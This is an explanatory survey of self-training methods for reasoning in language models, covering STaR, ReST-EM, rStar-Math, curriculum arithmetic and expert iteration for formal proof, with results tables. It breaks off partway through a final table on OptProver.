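With multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses get into the training data. Suppose a model can work out 30% of a set of five-option questions and guesses the rest. It guesses right on a fifth of the rest, or another 14% of the set. The program then keeps 44 explanations per 100 questions, and 14 of them, about a third, justify a guess. With two options per question, more than half of the kept explanations would justify a guess. Zelikman and colleagues list tasks with a high chance of guessing correctly as an open problem for STaR.

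STaR includes examples of flawed explanations that passed the filter because their answers were correct. One question describes a squirrel running home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. GPT-J noted that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree. Its math solutions sometimes had far fewer steps than the official ones. Most of these were mistakes that happened to give the right number, although a few were valid shortcuts.

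The explanations still improved on average. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The raters were 30% more likely to rank the STaR explanation above the few-shot one. They were also 74% more likely to prefer it to an explanation written by a person, but this is weak evidence about human ability because the human explanations came from people paid online, and one irrelevant sentence about rivers appeared in that dataset more than 400 times.

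Training on harder problems makes the contamination worse. When Koh and colleagues favoured hard questions without easier ones to balance them, flawed explanations with correct answers became 9% more common on average, as judged by GPT-4o. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to recompute the mathematics in each step before accepting a solution. This works for calculations but not for questions that involve none, such as where dogs bark.

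Hints can also cause errors. In one experiment, Zelikman and colleagues included hinted prompts in the training data, and the model learned that the marked option was always right. It explained why a man might be waiting at an airport and then chose the marked option, "train station". The problem also occurs in models newer than GPT-J. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) reports that a model often justified its verdict by writing that the prompt had provided the answer. The developers had to write a detailed new prompt and use a second model to remove explanations that did not read like independent analysis.

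Others have stopped giving the model the correct answer as a hint. Koh and colleagues turned rationalization off for mathematics because it clearly lowered accuracy, and *See, Think, Learn* (2025), which adapts STaR to questions about images, keeps only explanations that the model wrote without seeing the answer. The self-distillation methods of 2026 nevertheless again use a teacher that sees the answer.

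### EvoCoT: removing the help step by step

In EvoCoT, Liu and colleagues use the known answer without training the model to copy a finished explanation. When the model fails a problem in all eight attempts, they give it the answer and prompt it to write the steps. They keep the steps only if the model can use them to reach the correct answer.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model first receives the question with every step and only has to finish the solution, which is easy enough to earn rewards. The program then removes the last step, then the one before it, until only the question remains and the model has to find the whole solution.

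Liu and colleagues ran three rounds on models that had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

All three peaked in the second round, and Llama ended below its starting score. Even the largest gain, 3.1 points for R1-Qwen-1.5B, is uncertain because more than half of it came from AMC 2023, a set of only 40 competition problems. That model's accuracy on the training problems rose from 68.2% to 89.9%, so most of the improvement did not carry over to new problems.

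STaR does even worse in a simpler comparison. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on their own checked explanations, as STaR does. The original Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 40.3 to 36.9, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 51.2. Training on its own correct explanations helped GPT-J, which could barely reason, but made this stronger model worse.

Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to problems for which the model cannot write valid steps even when given the answer. In one, a juggler starts with three objects and adds two a week for five weeks, which makes 13. Qwen2.5-7B miscounted the weeks and got 11, then gave 13 as the answer because the prompt required it. About 10% of the problems that stayed unsolved had wrong answers in the key, which training could not fix. They suggest that others required knowledge the model had not gained in pre-training.

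### What the rejected attempts contain

STaR discards explanations that lead to wrong answers, so its training data contains only direct routes to an answer. Xiang and colleagues propose keeping the whole search, including the mistakes, whenever it ends in a solution that passes a check. In a related experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on several wrong solutions followed by a correct one. The model learned to make more attempts at harder problems, averaging 2.45 on the easiest level and 5.84 on the hardest. Its accuracy improved by only 2%.

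Failures also contain information about when a model should doubt itself. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, argue that training only on successes damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They ask the model whether its answer is correct and take the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as its confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. For example, a group with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy has a gap of 0.3.

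After three rounds of STaR, Qwen-3-4B's error rose from 0.093 to 0.273, while its accuracy rose from 40.7% to 43.2%. But Llama-3-8B's error barely changed (0.496 to 0.494), and Qwen-3-8B's fell from 0.196 to 0.179. STaR therefore harms some models, but not as consistently as Yeom and colleagues describe. Their method also trains the model to answer "no" about its wrong solutions. With this method, Qwen-3-4B's error was 0.137, about half of STaR's, but Qwen-3-1.7B's rose from 0.101 to 0.297.

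The same experiments can be used to test whether the gains compound. Yeom and colleagues tested each model on 500 mathematics problems before and after STaR, using either one sampled answer or the most common of 30.

| Model | One sample, before and after | Vote of 30, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 1.8%, 3.2% | 3.8%, 4.4% |
| Llama-3-3B | 5.4%, 4.8% | 10.6%, 15.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.8%, 10.4% | 23.6%, 21.6% |
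| Qwen-3-1.7B | 29.6%, 37.2% | 39.6%, 48.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 36.6%, 41.8% | 54.6%, 54.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 40.8%, 47.8% | 58.0%, 57.8% |

Qwen-3-1.7B improved both with one sample and with a vote over 30, which a productive next round requires. Qwen-3-8B gained seven points with one sample but nothing with voting, so the benefit of voting shrank from 17.2 points to 10.0. STaR had trained it to reach on the first try more of the answers it could already find by voting.

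## Repeated rejection sampling and search: ReST-EM and rStar-Math

STaR keeps at most one explanation per question in each round. Later methods sample many attempts at each problem, and rStar-Math (January 2025) searches for a solution one step at a time. Both approaches find correct solutions that a single attempt misses, so the next model has more training data.

### Distinct solutions matter more than many solutions

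Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, studied one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned LLaMA models of several sizes on the worked solutions in GSM8K. Each model then wrote 100 solutions to every training question, and a program removed those with a wrong answer or a miscalculation.

Many of the remaining solutions were nearly identical, so the program kept one for each distinct list of equations. Yuan and colleagues then trained the original pre-trained model on these solutions and the ones from the dataset.

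| Model | Accuracy, dataset solutions only | Accuracy, sampled solutions added | Correct solutions per question | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The 33-billion-parameter model produced the most correct solutions but the fewest distinct ones, and its accuracy did not improve. Yuan and colleagues think it had overfitted the training questions, so its samples mostly repeated each other. For the smaller models, training on all the duplicates took much longer and gave about the same accuracy as removing them.

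Drawing more samples adds new solutions slowly. For LLaMA 7B, going from 50 samples to 100 raised the number of distinct solutions per question from 3.94 to 5.25. Pooling samples from several models raised the number to about 13, and LLaMA 7B reached 49.3% when trained on the pooled data. Some of those solutions came from larger models, so part of this gain is ordinary distillation from a stronger teacher.

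### ReST-EM as expectation-maximisation

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, repeated the round several times on Google's PaLM 2 models. They named the method ReST-EM after expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating something unobserved and fitting a model to the estimate. ReST-EM estimates the solutions the model would write if it were always right.

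Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model writes solution y to problem x. The model's chance of solving the problem, S(x), is the sum of p(y|x) over all correct solutions. For any set of probabilities q(y) that covers only correct solutions,

log S(x) ≥ Σ q(y) log [p(y|x) / q(y)].

Each round raises the right-hand side in two steps:

1. The E-step keeps the model fixed and chooses the best q. This is q(y) = p(y|x)/S(x) for correct solutions and zero for wrong ones, which makes the two sides equal.
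2. The M-step keeps q fixed and changes the model's weights to increase Σ q(y) log p(y|x). This is ordinary fine-tuning on solutions drawn from q.

Suppose a model can write four solutions to a problem. Two are wrong, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.15, and two are correct, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.35. The E-step drops the wrong solutions and divides the probabilities of the correct ones by 0.35, which gives 0.86 and 0.14. A model that matched these probabilities would always solve the problem, but it would still write the first correct solution six times as often as the second.

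If both steps were exact, the average of log S over the training problems could never fall, though this guarantee does not extend to new problems. Nobody can list every possible solution, so Singh and colleagues approximated the E-step by sampling. They drew 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems in APPS, a programming test. They checked the MATH solutions against an answer key and the programs with unit tests, discarded the failures, and put at most ten solutions per problem into the training data.

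Like STaR, ReST-EM fine-tunes the original model in every round. Fine-tuning the previous round's model instead worked about as well on APPS but transferred less well to HumanEval, another programming test. Singh and colleagues left out STaR's hints because, in early trials, the hints led to many more solutions with a correct answer but wrong reasoning.

### What the rounds of ReST-EM added

PaLM 2-L, the largest model, made most of its gain on MATH in the first round. It reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, the first round also helped most, and the second lowered accuracy on both APPS and HumanEval.

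Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily throughout. Singh and colleagues therefore suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has less than a third as many training problems as MATH.

A developer could also draw all the samples in one large round. When Singh and colleagues drew three times as many samples from the original PaLM 2-L and trained once, the trained model scored 40.3%, 1.6 points below the result of three rounds. That difference is hard to interpret by itself, since variation between runs probably explains why accuracy dipped slightly in another of their experiments when they doubled the number of training problems.

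A later comparison supports them. *Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared three rounds with ten samples per question to one round with thirty, using three Qwen2.5 models. Three rounds did better for every model on both a mathematics test and a medical one, by 2.3 points on average.

ReST-EM also outperformed training on human solutions. Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH problems that PaLM 2-L had solved and trained the model either on one human solution to each or on one of its own. The model's own solutions gave higher accuracy, possibly because they were closer to what it would normally write. Using several solutions per problem and more rounds raised accuracy further. But the smaller PaLM 2-S improved more when trained on solutions from the stronger PaLM 2-L than on its own.

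Amplification, here taking the most common of 64 answers, also gave better results after ReST-EM, scoring 48.8% compared with 44.0% for the original PaLM 2-L. Another round of training would therefore have started from better answers.

The scores from both 2023 studies are now out of date. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 64.0% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on about 1,000 worked solutions, with less than a twentieth as many parameters as LLaMA 33B. Researchers still use both studies' methods as baselines.

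### Why hard problems drop out of the training data

In the exact E-step, the probabilities for each problem add up to 1, so a problem that the model rarely solves counts as much as an easy one. Sampling removes this balance. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one correct solution in 32 attempts is only 1 − 0.99^32, or 27.5%.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 32 | Average number of successes |
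|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 16 |
| 10% | 96.6% | 3.2 |
| 1% | 27.5% | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.032 |

If a model solves each of 1,000 problems half the time and each of another 1,000 only 1% of the time, sampling 32 solutions per problem yields about 16,000 correct solutions for the first group and 320 for the second. ReST-EM keeps at most ten per problem, which cuts the first group to almost 10,000 training examples. This reduces the imbalance but adds no solutions for the harder group, where about 725 problems have none.

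Another round can help if the model improves on these problems in the meantime. Training that raises the success rate from 1% to 2% raises the chance of finding a solution in the next 32 attempts to 48%. If the rate stays at 1%, the next round will again miss most of them. At that rate, a 95% chance of solving each problem would require about 300 attempts.

Singh and colleagues' results fit this pattern. ReST-EM improved accuracy at every difficulty level, but it helped most on problems the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

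*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tries to get more from hard problems by joining wrong solutions to a correct one, as Xiang and colleagues did, with text between them that prompts the model to reconsider. Training examples are longer when the teacher fails more often and its mistakes vary more. The paper reports higher accuracy than rejection-sampling fine-tuning, particularly on hard problems, but the method still requires at least one correct solution.

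### Searching for solutions with rStar-Math

Singh and colleagues suggested adding search to the E-step, as expert iteration does in board games. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research Asia, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The team collected 747,000 math problems with known answers, including some written by GPT-4.

The search builds a tree in which each branch is one step of a solution. The model proposes several next steps, each consisting of an explanation and a few lines of Python code. A program runs each proposal's code together with the code from all earlier steps and discards any proposal that causes an error.

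This check catches only some mistakes. If a step should find the price of a $50 item after a 20% discount, code that wrongly computes 0.2 × 50 runs without error, just as the correct 0.8 × 50 does. The mistake usually shows up only when the final answer doesn't match the key.

To choose among the remaining steps, the program selects the one with the highest value of

Q(s) + c √(ln N(parent) / N(s)),

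where N counts visits and c sets how much the search explores, as in AlphaGo Zero, and the parent is the step before s. Every attempt that passes through a step adds 1 to its total if the final answer is correct and subtracts 1 if it is wrong. Q(s) is this total divided by N(s). For example, a step that led to 12 correct answers and 4 wrong ones has a Q of (12 − 4)/16 = 0.5.

For each problem, Guan and colleagues train the student on the two correct solutions with the highest average Q. An Olympiad problem can therefore supply as many examples as an easy one once the search has solved it twice. Selecting by Q also helps exclude solutions that reach the correct answer through doubtful steps, because those steps tend to lead to wrong answers in other attempts.

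### The process preference model

The answer key can guide the search during training, but the model has no key for new problems. rStar-Math therefore trains a second 7-billion-parameter model, called a process preference model, to judge individual steps. Guan and colleagues make it from the student by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that produces a score between −1 and 1.

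They could have trained it to predict each step's Q, but those values are noisy. Even after many attempts, Q rarely shows which of two good steps is better, although it separates good steps from bad ones fairly reliably. For each point in a solution, they therefore take the two steps with the highest Q and the two with the lowest. The high-rated steps must lead to a correct answer and the low-rated ones to a wrong answer. This gives four pairs, and for each pair the training loss is

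−log σ(r₊ − r₋), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the good and bad steps. If the model gives both the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.37 if the good step scores 0.6 and the bad one −0.2. Only the difference matters, so the training never needs an exact value for a step.

Evaluating individual steps improved accuracy much more than training on preference pairs did. The same final student reached 65.3% on Olympiad Bench, a set of competition problems, with the preference model and 62.9% with a model trained to predict Q directly. It reached 55.1% with a model that evaluated only complete solutions and so could not guide the search.

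### What changed in each round

rStar-Math ran four rounds of search and training. A problem entered the training data only if the search had solved it, so the share of problems solved measures how much of the problem set each student could learn from.

| Round | Model that wrote the solutions | Main change | All problems solved | Olympiad-level problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct (236 billion parameters) | Eight search attempts per problem, no trained judge | 60.17% | 20.99% |
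| 2 | Student from round 1 (7 billion) | At least 16 attempts, enough to train a reliable preference model | 66.60% | 56.04% |
| 3 | Student from round 2 | The preference model guides the search | 77.86% | 62.16% |
| 4 | Student from round 3 | Many more attempts at unsolved problems | 90.25% | 80.58% |

The first round of rStar-Math distills from a stronger model, although the abstract describes the method as working "without distillation from superior models". The 7-billion-parameter model was too weak to start alone, so its first training data came from a model more than 30 times its size. From the second round on, each student trained on solutions that the previous student had found.

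Coverage improved in the fourth round partly because Guan and colleagues used more computation. When 16 attempts failed, they ran another 64, then raised the number to 128 if necessary, and they repeated some searches with different random seeds. For a problem with a 1% success rate per independent attempt, going from 16 to 128 attempts raises the chance of a solution from 15% to 72%, even if the model has not improved.

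rStar-Math stopped after this round because few of the remaining unsolved problems were usable. A manual check of 20 of them found that 19 had wrong answers in the answer key.

### Scores with and without search

Guan and colleagues tested each student both without search, where it wrote one solution, and with search, where the program produced 8 solutions (16 for AIME) and the preference model from the same round chose the best.

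| Model | MATH, without and with search | AIME 2024, without and with search | Olympiad Bench, without and with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training | 58.8%, not tested | 0.0%, not tested | 21.8%, not tested |
| Round 1 | 69.6%, 75.2% | 3.3%, 10.0% | 34.7%, 35.7% |
| Round 2 | 73.6%, 86.6% | 10.0%, 43.3% | 39.0%, 59.4% |
| Round 3 | 75.8%, 87.0% | 16.7%, 46.7% | 44.1%, 61.6% |
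| Round 4 | 78.4%, 89.4% | 26.7%, 50.0% | 47.1%, 65.3% |

Both columns rise in every round. The AIME scores are the least certain, because that test has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

The best-known result, a rise on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%, combines training with a search over 64 solutions at test time. Without the search or the judge, the student rose to 78.4%, and this is the gain that matters for building a faster model.

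Most of the later improvement in scores with search came from the preference model. Replacing the first preference model with the fourth, while keeping the first-round student, raised the MATH score from 75.2% to 87.0%. Using the fourth-round student as well added only 2.4 points.

Search kept a large lead over the student through the final round, as it did in AlphaGo Zero. On MATH, the lead was 13.0 points after the second round and 11.0 after the fourth. On Olympiad Bench, it was 20.4 and 18.2. The third-round student gained 2.2 points on MATH, about a sixth of search's lead over the previous student, and the fourth-round student gained 2.6, a little under a quarter. These fractions are rough because the search that produced the training data also had access to the answer key.

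### Whether rStar-Math passed imitation

The first-round student was trained on selected solutions from the 236-billion-parameter model, so its 69.6% on MATH is a fair estimate of what imitation alone achieves. Three more rounds added 8.8 points. The final student also beat the large model on five of seven tests when neither used search. It trailed on AMC 2023 (47.5% against 57.5%) and GSM8K (89.7% against 94.9%).

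Search probably made the difference in the later rounds. Guan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rejection-sampled solutions, choosing two correct ones per problem from 32 attempts by the third-round student. The resulting model scored 73.4% on MATH, below the 75.8% of the student that generated the solutions, and its other scores were about the same or mixed. Ordinary rejection sampling had roughly plateaued by that stage, while training on the fourth round's search results raised the MATH score to 78.4%.

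rStar-Math compares less favourably with other training methods. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 82.6% on MATH without search, 4.2 points higher than the final rStar-Math student. Qwen's version also did better on GSM8K, AMC 2023 and an English version of the Chinese college entrance exam, but worse on AIME, Olympiad Bench and College Math.

Guan and colleagues report strong results for four student models, but only Qwen2.5-Math-7B went through the four rounds. They trained the other three once, on the solutions from Qwen's last round, and used Qwen's preference model to guide their search. The rise of Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, from 41.4% to 86.4% on MATH therefore came from one distillation from a larger model plus search over 64 solutions. This shows that the data was useful to other models, but it doesn't show that they could have improved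 themselves in the same way.

### Five rounds on medical questions

The original ReST-EM experiments ended after three rounds. Zhong and colleagues ran both STaR and ReST-EM for five rounds, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and MedQA, a set of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They first fine-tuned the model on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. In each round, they had it attempt about 8,000 more questions and used an answer key to select which of its responses to train on.

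| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 38.10% | 35.98% | 37.78% | 38.49% |
| ReST-EM | 38.10% | 41.63% | 42.81% | 45.48% |
| HSIR, their own method | 38.10% | 45.33% | 46.50% | 46.58% |

The performance of both STaR and ReST-EM was still rising in the third of five rounds but later fell. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted easy questions. These questions supplied most of the training data, and even the larger Qwen2.5-7B found no correct solution to more than 500 questions in ten attempts.

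Lucky guesses may also contribute, as they can in STaR. Ten random guesses at a four-option question include at least one correct answer 94% of the time. Zhong and colleagues did not measure how often lucky guesses entered the training data.

HSIR tries to rebalance the data towards hard questions by reusing parts of failed attempts. A program looks for a point where the model stated the correct answer before changing its answer. It cuts the attempt there, and the model answers five more times from that point. Qwen2.5 models failed some questions in all ten attempts, and nearly 70% of those questions had at least one attempt that the program could cut in this way.

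The rescued reasoning can be weak. In one example, the model wrote "perhaps the answer is D" and then switched to C. The program cut the trace after D because D was the correct answer in the key. With only four options, a model will often mention the right answer even when its reasoning is poor.

HSIR also removes repetitive traces, so its results do not come from rebalancing alone. After one round on MedQA, ReST-EM scored 41.63%. Adding rescued traces alone raised the score to 44.46%, removing repetitive traces alone raised it to 42.66%, and doing both raised it to 45.33%. On GSM8K, removing repetitive traces helped more than adding rescued ones.

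Zhong and colleagues estimated the imitation level by training the same models on DeepSeek-R1's traces for all the questions. On GSM8K, three rounds of ReST-EM passed that level for all three Qwen2.5 models, and the smallest scored 75.1%, compared with 71.6% from imitation. On MedQA, ReST-EM fell short for all three, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.3%, compared with 74.0% from imitation. This is probably because medical questions depend more on facts, which a model cannot learn by sampling its own answers.

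HSIR's gains on MedQA also shrank. The smallest model improved by 7.23 points in the first round, 1.17 in the second and 0.08, or one question out of 1,273, in the third. Its third-round score equalled the imitation level. Accuracy kept rising in the fourth and fifth rounds, but the gains got smaller, and Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that self-training has an upper limit.

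## Arithmetic and formal proof: harder problems in each round

STaR, ReST-EM and rStar-Math used fixed sets of problems, so the model had less to learn from them as it improved. Developers can avoid this by making the problems harder in each round. In arithmetic, they can simply use longer numbers. In formal proof, where a program checks every step, they need new statements that the model can only just prove.

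### Adding longer numbers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) taught a small model to add numbers far longer than any in its original training data. The model was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 14 million parameters.

Their first experiment used reversed addition, which writes every number with its last digit first. The sum 85513 + 68719 = 154232 becomes 31558 + 91786 = 232451. This order suits a model that writes one digit at a time, because each digit of the answer depends only on one digit from each number and a carry. In the usual order, the first digit can depend on a carry that starts at the other end.

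Training has four steps:

1. The researchers train the model on 2 million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits.
2. They generate 50,000 problems with 17-digit numbers, and the model answers them.
3. They train the model on these answers and all the earlier data, drawing half of the examples from the newest set.
4. The new model answers problems with 18-digit numbers, and the process repeats with one more digit each time.

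Nobody checks the model's answers, yet it remained almost perfectly accurate up to 100 digits. The abstract describes a rise from 10 digits to 100, but this experiment started with correct sums of up to 16 digits.

The model writes only one answer to each problem, so these rounds include distillation but no amplification in the usual sense. They work because a model that can add 16-digit numbers can usually add 17-digit ones, and training on those prepares it to add 18-digit ones. Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and Parkes (2023) that used amplification. In each round, the model solved sums with written steps and then learned to give the answers directly. It progressed from 6-digit sums to 24-digit ones.

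### Filtering without an answer key

Addition in the usual order is harder, and unfiltered training collapsed within ten rounds. The wrong answers were often too short, so Lee and colleagues removed answers that were much shorter than the longest one in their batch. For example, the sum of two 20-digit numbers has 20 or 21 digits. If the longest answer has 21 digits, the filter removes any answer with fewer than 19. A 19-digit answer passes even though it must be wrong, but the filter removed enough errors to keep training stable. The model started with numbers of up to 10 digits, and after 60 rounds it was more than 98% accurate on numbers of up to 70 digits.

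For multiplication with written steps, the researchers added a majority vote. They trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them produced it. The models averaged 31% accuracy when multiplying 5-digit numbers by 6-digit ones, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. The vote works because models that make different mistakes rarely produce the same wrong answer.

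Without filtering, accuracy on 6-by-6-digit multiplication was 13.7% after seven rounds. With both filters, the models were nearly perfect up to 9-by-9 digits after 31 rounds, although the vote required training five models instead of one. In another test, where models had to find paths through mazes, a vote among three models worked about as well as a program that checked the paths.

### How errors spread

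A wrong answer that passes the filter becomes training data. The next model then answers longer problems less accurately, which puts more errors into the following round's training data. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. A model that started at 100% accuracy would fall to 43% after 84 rounds if each round preserved 99% of the previous round's accuracy, but only to 92% if each preserved 99.9%.

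The real process is less regular than this calculation. To find out how many errors a model can tolerate, Lee and colleagues added mistakes to the training answers after round 5 or round 20 and then ran five more rounds. Small numbers of mistakes did little harm, but accuracy collapsed once there were too many. Mistakes like the model's own, such as missing final digits, did more damage than random numbers, probably because consistent mistakes are easier to learn. The model tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five.

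The model also kept repeating individual mistakes. It became less accurate over later rounds on the 19-digit problems it had first answered wrongly, because it kept training on its own wrong answers. It could still learn to add longer numbers if wrong answers remained rare in its training data.

### Why arithmetic compounds

This is the clearest example of compounding in a language-model architecture. Each round made the next one possible, and the models got better at generalizing to longer numbers. Later models were more than 99% accurate on numbers several digits longer than any they had trained on, so the researchers could increase the length faster.

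Suppose a model can always handle numbers 10% longer than those in its training data. If each round extends the training data by the full 10%, the length grows exponentially and passes 100 digits after 20 rounds instead of 84. In the multiplication experiment, a faster schedule took 19 rounds instead of 41 to go from 5-by-5 to 10-by-10 digits. For addition, Lee and colleagues chose the new lengths by measuring accuracy on a test set, which requires knowing the correct answers. Pre-trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters improved faster than the small model.

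Addition has advantages that few other tasks share. The same short procedure works for numbers of any length, and a program can generate unlimited problems of exactly the right difficulty. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a comparable measure of difficulty for mathematics or language in general. The model must also have some success on slightly harder problems before it trains on them. It has no such success with multiplication without written steps, so the rounds cannot start.

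### Expert iteration with a proof checker

Formal proof covers more of mathematics than arithmetic does, and proofs can be checked reliably. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Lean rejects a proof if any step is invalid, whereas STaR could accept bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

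Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, used this check to run expert iteration on a language model with 774 million parameters. A prover has no opponent that improves along with it, as AlphaGo Zero had in self-play. The researchers expected a large set of statements of varied difficulty to serve the same purpose, because proving the easier ones would prepare the model for the harder ones.

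The model first learned from human proofs in mathlib, Lean's main library. To prove a new statement, a search program repeatedly picks an unfinished goal and has the model suggest eight tactics for it, up to 512 times. It picks the goal that the model expects to have the shortest proof. The model rates each goal from 0 (no proof found) to 10 (a very short proof), and the goal's value is

v = Σ b · p(b) / 10,

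where p(b) is the probability the model gives to rating b. A goal that the model considers equally likely to deserve 0 or 10 has a value of 0.5.

In each round, the program runs one proof search for each of about 25,000 statements from mathlib. It adds any new proofs to the training data, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on the enlarged set. Goals left unproved in a successful search are also useful for training the model to recognise dead ends.

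| Training | Held-out mathlib statements proved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Human proofs only | 46.7% |
| After learning from its first searches | 56.3% |
| After eight more rounds | 62.6% |

The final model was 15.9 percentage points above the imitation level. Progress over the last eight rounds followed a logarithmic curve, in which each doubling of the number of rounds adds about the same amount. On an exact logarithmic curve, the first of the eight rounds would add about 2.0 points and the last only 0.3. The benefit of eight attempts over one also shrank, from 10.0 points to 8.1.

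Polu and colleagues found that training was a better use of compute than more searching. Expert iteration improved much faster than a version that kept searching without retraining the model, even after they adjusted for expert iteration's extra compute.

The researchers tested the effect of difficulty with 5,600 computer-generated inequalities, supplied without proofs. The generator combined known inequalities at depths from 0 to 6, and the model had seen proofs of only 100 easy examples. Expert iteration proved six of the 800 inequalities at the greatest depth, while searching without training proved none. The easier inequalities therefore helped the model prove some of the hardest, although it still failed on more than 99% of the hardest group.

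Adding these inequalities and 327 hand-translated exercises to the training problems also helped on miniF2F, a test of competition mathematics. The model proved 29.6% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 27.2% after training on mathlib alone. The full run used the equivalent of about 2,000 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. The final model rarely managed proofs that needed more than two or three difficult steps in a row.

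Later projects searched on a much larger scale. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024) reports using more than 20,000 CPU-days on one large collection of problems and proving or disproving 17% of them.

### STP: a model that writes conjectures

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) reports that expert iteration soon plateaus because the prover finds too few correct proofs. As in ReST-EM, a problem the model almost never solves adds very little to the training data, so an easier related statement is more useful.

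In STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), a language model writes such statements. The model acts as both a conjecturer, which proposes new theorems, and a prover, which tries to prove them along with the original problems. Lean checks the proofs, and the correct ones become training data for the prover. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover could only just prove. As the prover improves, some of these become too easy to qualify, so the conjecturer has to produce harder ones.

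STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large set of formal problems, after generating 51.3 billion tokens in training. The best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.1%. That result came from a different system, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from STP's conjectures. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the final model proved 65.0% of miniF2F but only 8 of 644 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university competition.

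A conjecturer can also produce too little variety. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when they start from varied statements, and that the changing data can make training unstable. A prover could then keep getting better at proving its own conjectures without getting any closer to solving the original problems.

Most mathematical work on self-play assumes that the players compete, so theory offers limited guidance here. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) instead analyses when a cooperating prover and conjecturer can expand the set of theorems the prover can prove.

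Developers can also get more problems by automatically translating existing ones into formal language. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes how Goedel-Prover combined this with a series of provers, each trained on the proofs that earlier ones had found.

### AlphaProof: variations on the target problem

AlphaProof used translated problems and new ones it generated itself. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes its training, and the company published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about one million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs with a language model and the AlphaZero algorithm, and trained on those that Lean accepted. Because it could train on disproofs, it could also learn from false statements, including those made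 false by translation errors.

This training took weeks and covered millions of statements. During the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof generated variations of the contest problems and continued training on them until it found a full solution. A variation might be easier to prove because it adds an assumption or asks only about a special case. Training on that proof can then make the original problem easier.

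AlphaProof solved three of the six contest problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for the others, while contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours. People also translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. Google DeepMind did not say in its announcement how many of the solutions depended on training during the contest, so it is unclear how much the variations helped.

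This use of the cycle aims to solve one hard problem rather than to build a faster model. Training on variations of the problem takes a great deal of compute, which is worthwhile if the solution is valuable enough. Later answers take less compute only if what the model learns from one problem also helps with others.

### OptProver: most of the gain in the first round

Recent work suggests that most of the benefit of expert iteration can come early. In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) adapted a 7-billion-parameter prover from competition problems to optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of a function, and tested it on 400 problems.

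| Model | Proved in one attempt | Proved in up to 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V2, the starting model | 13.25% | 32.00% |
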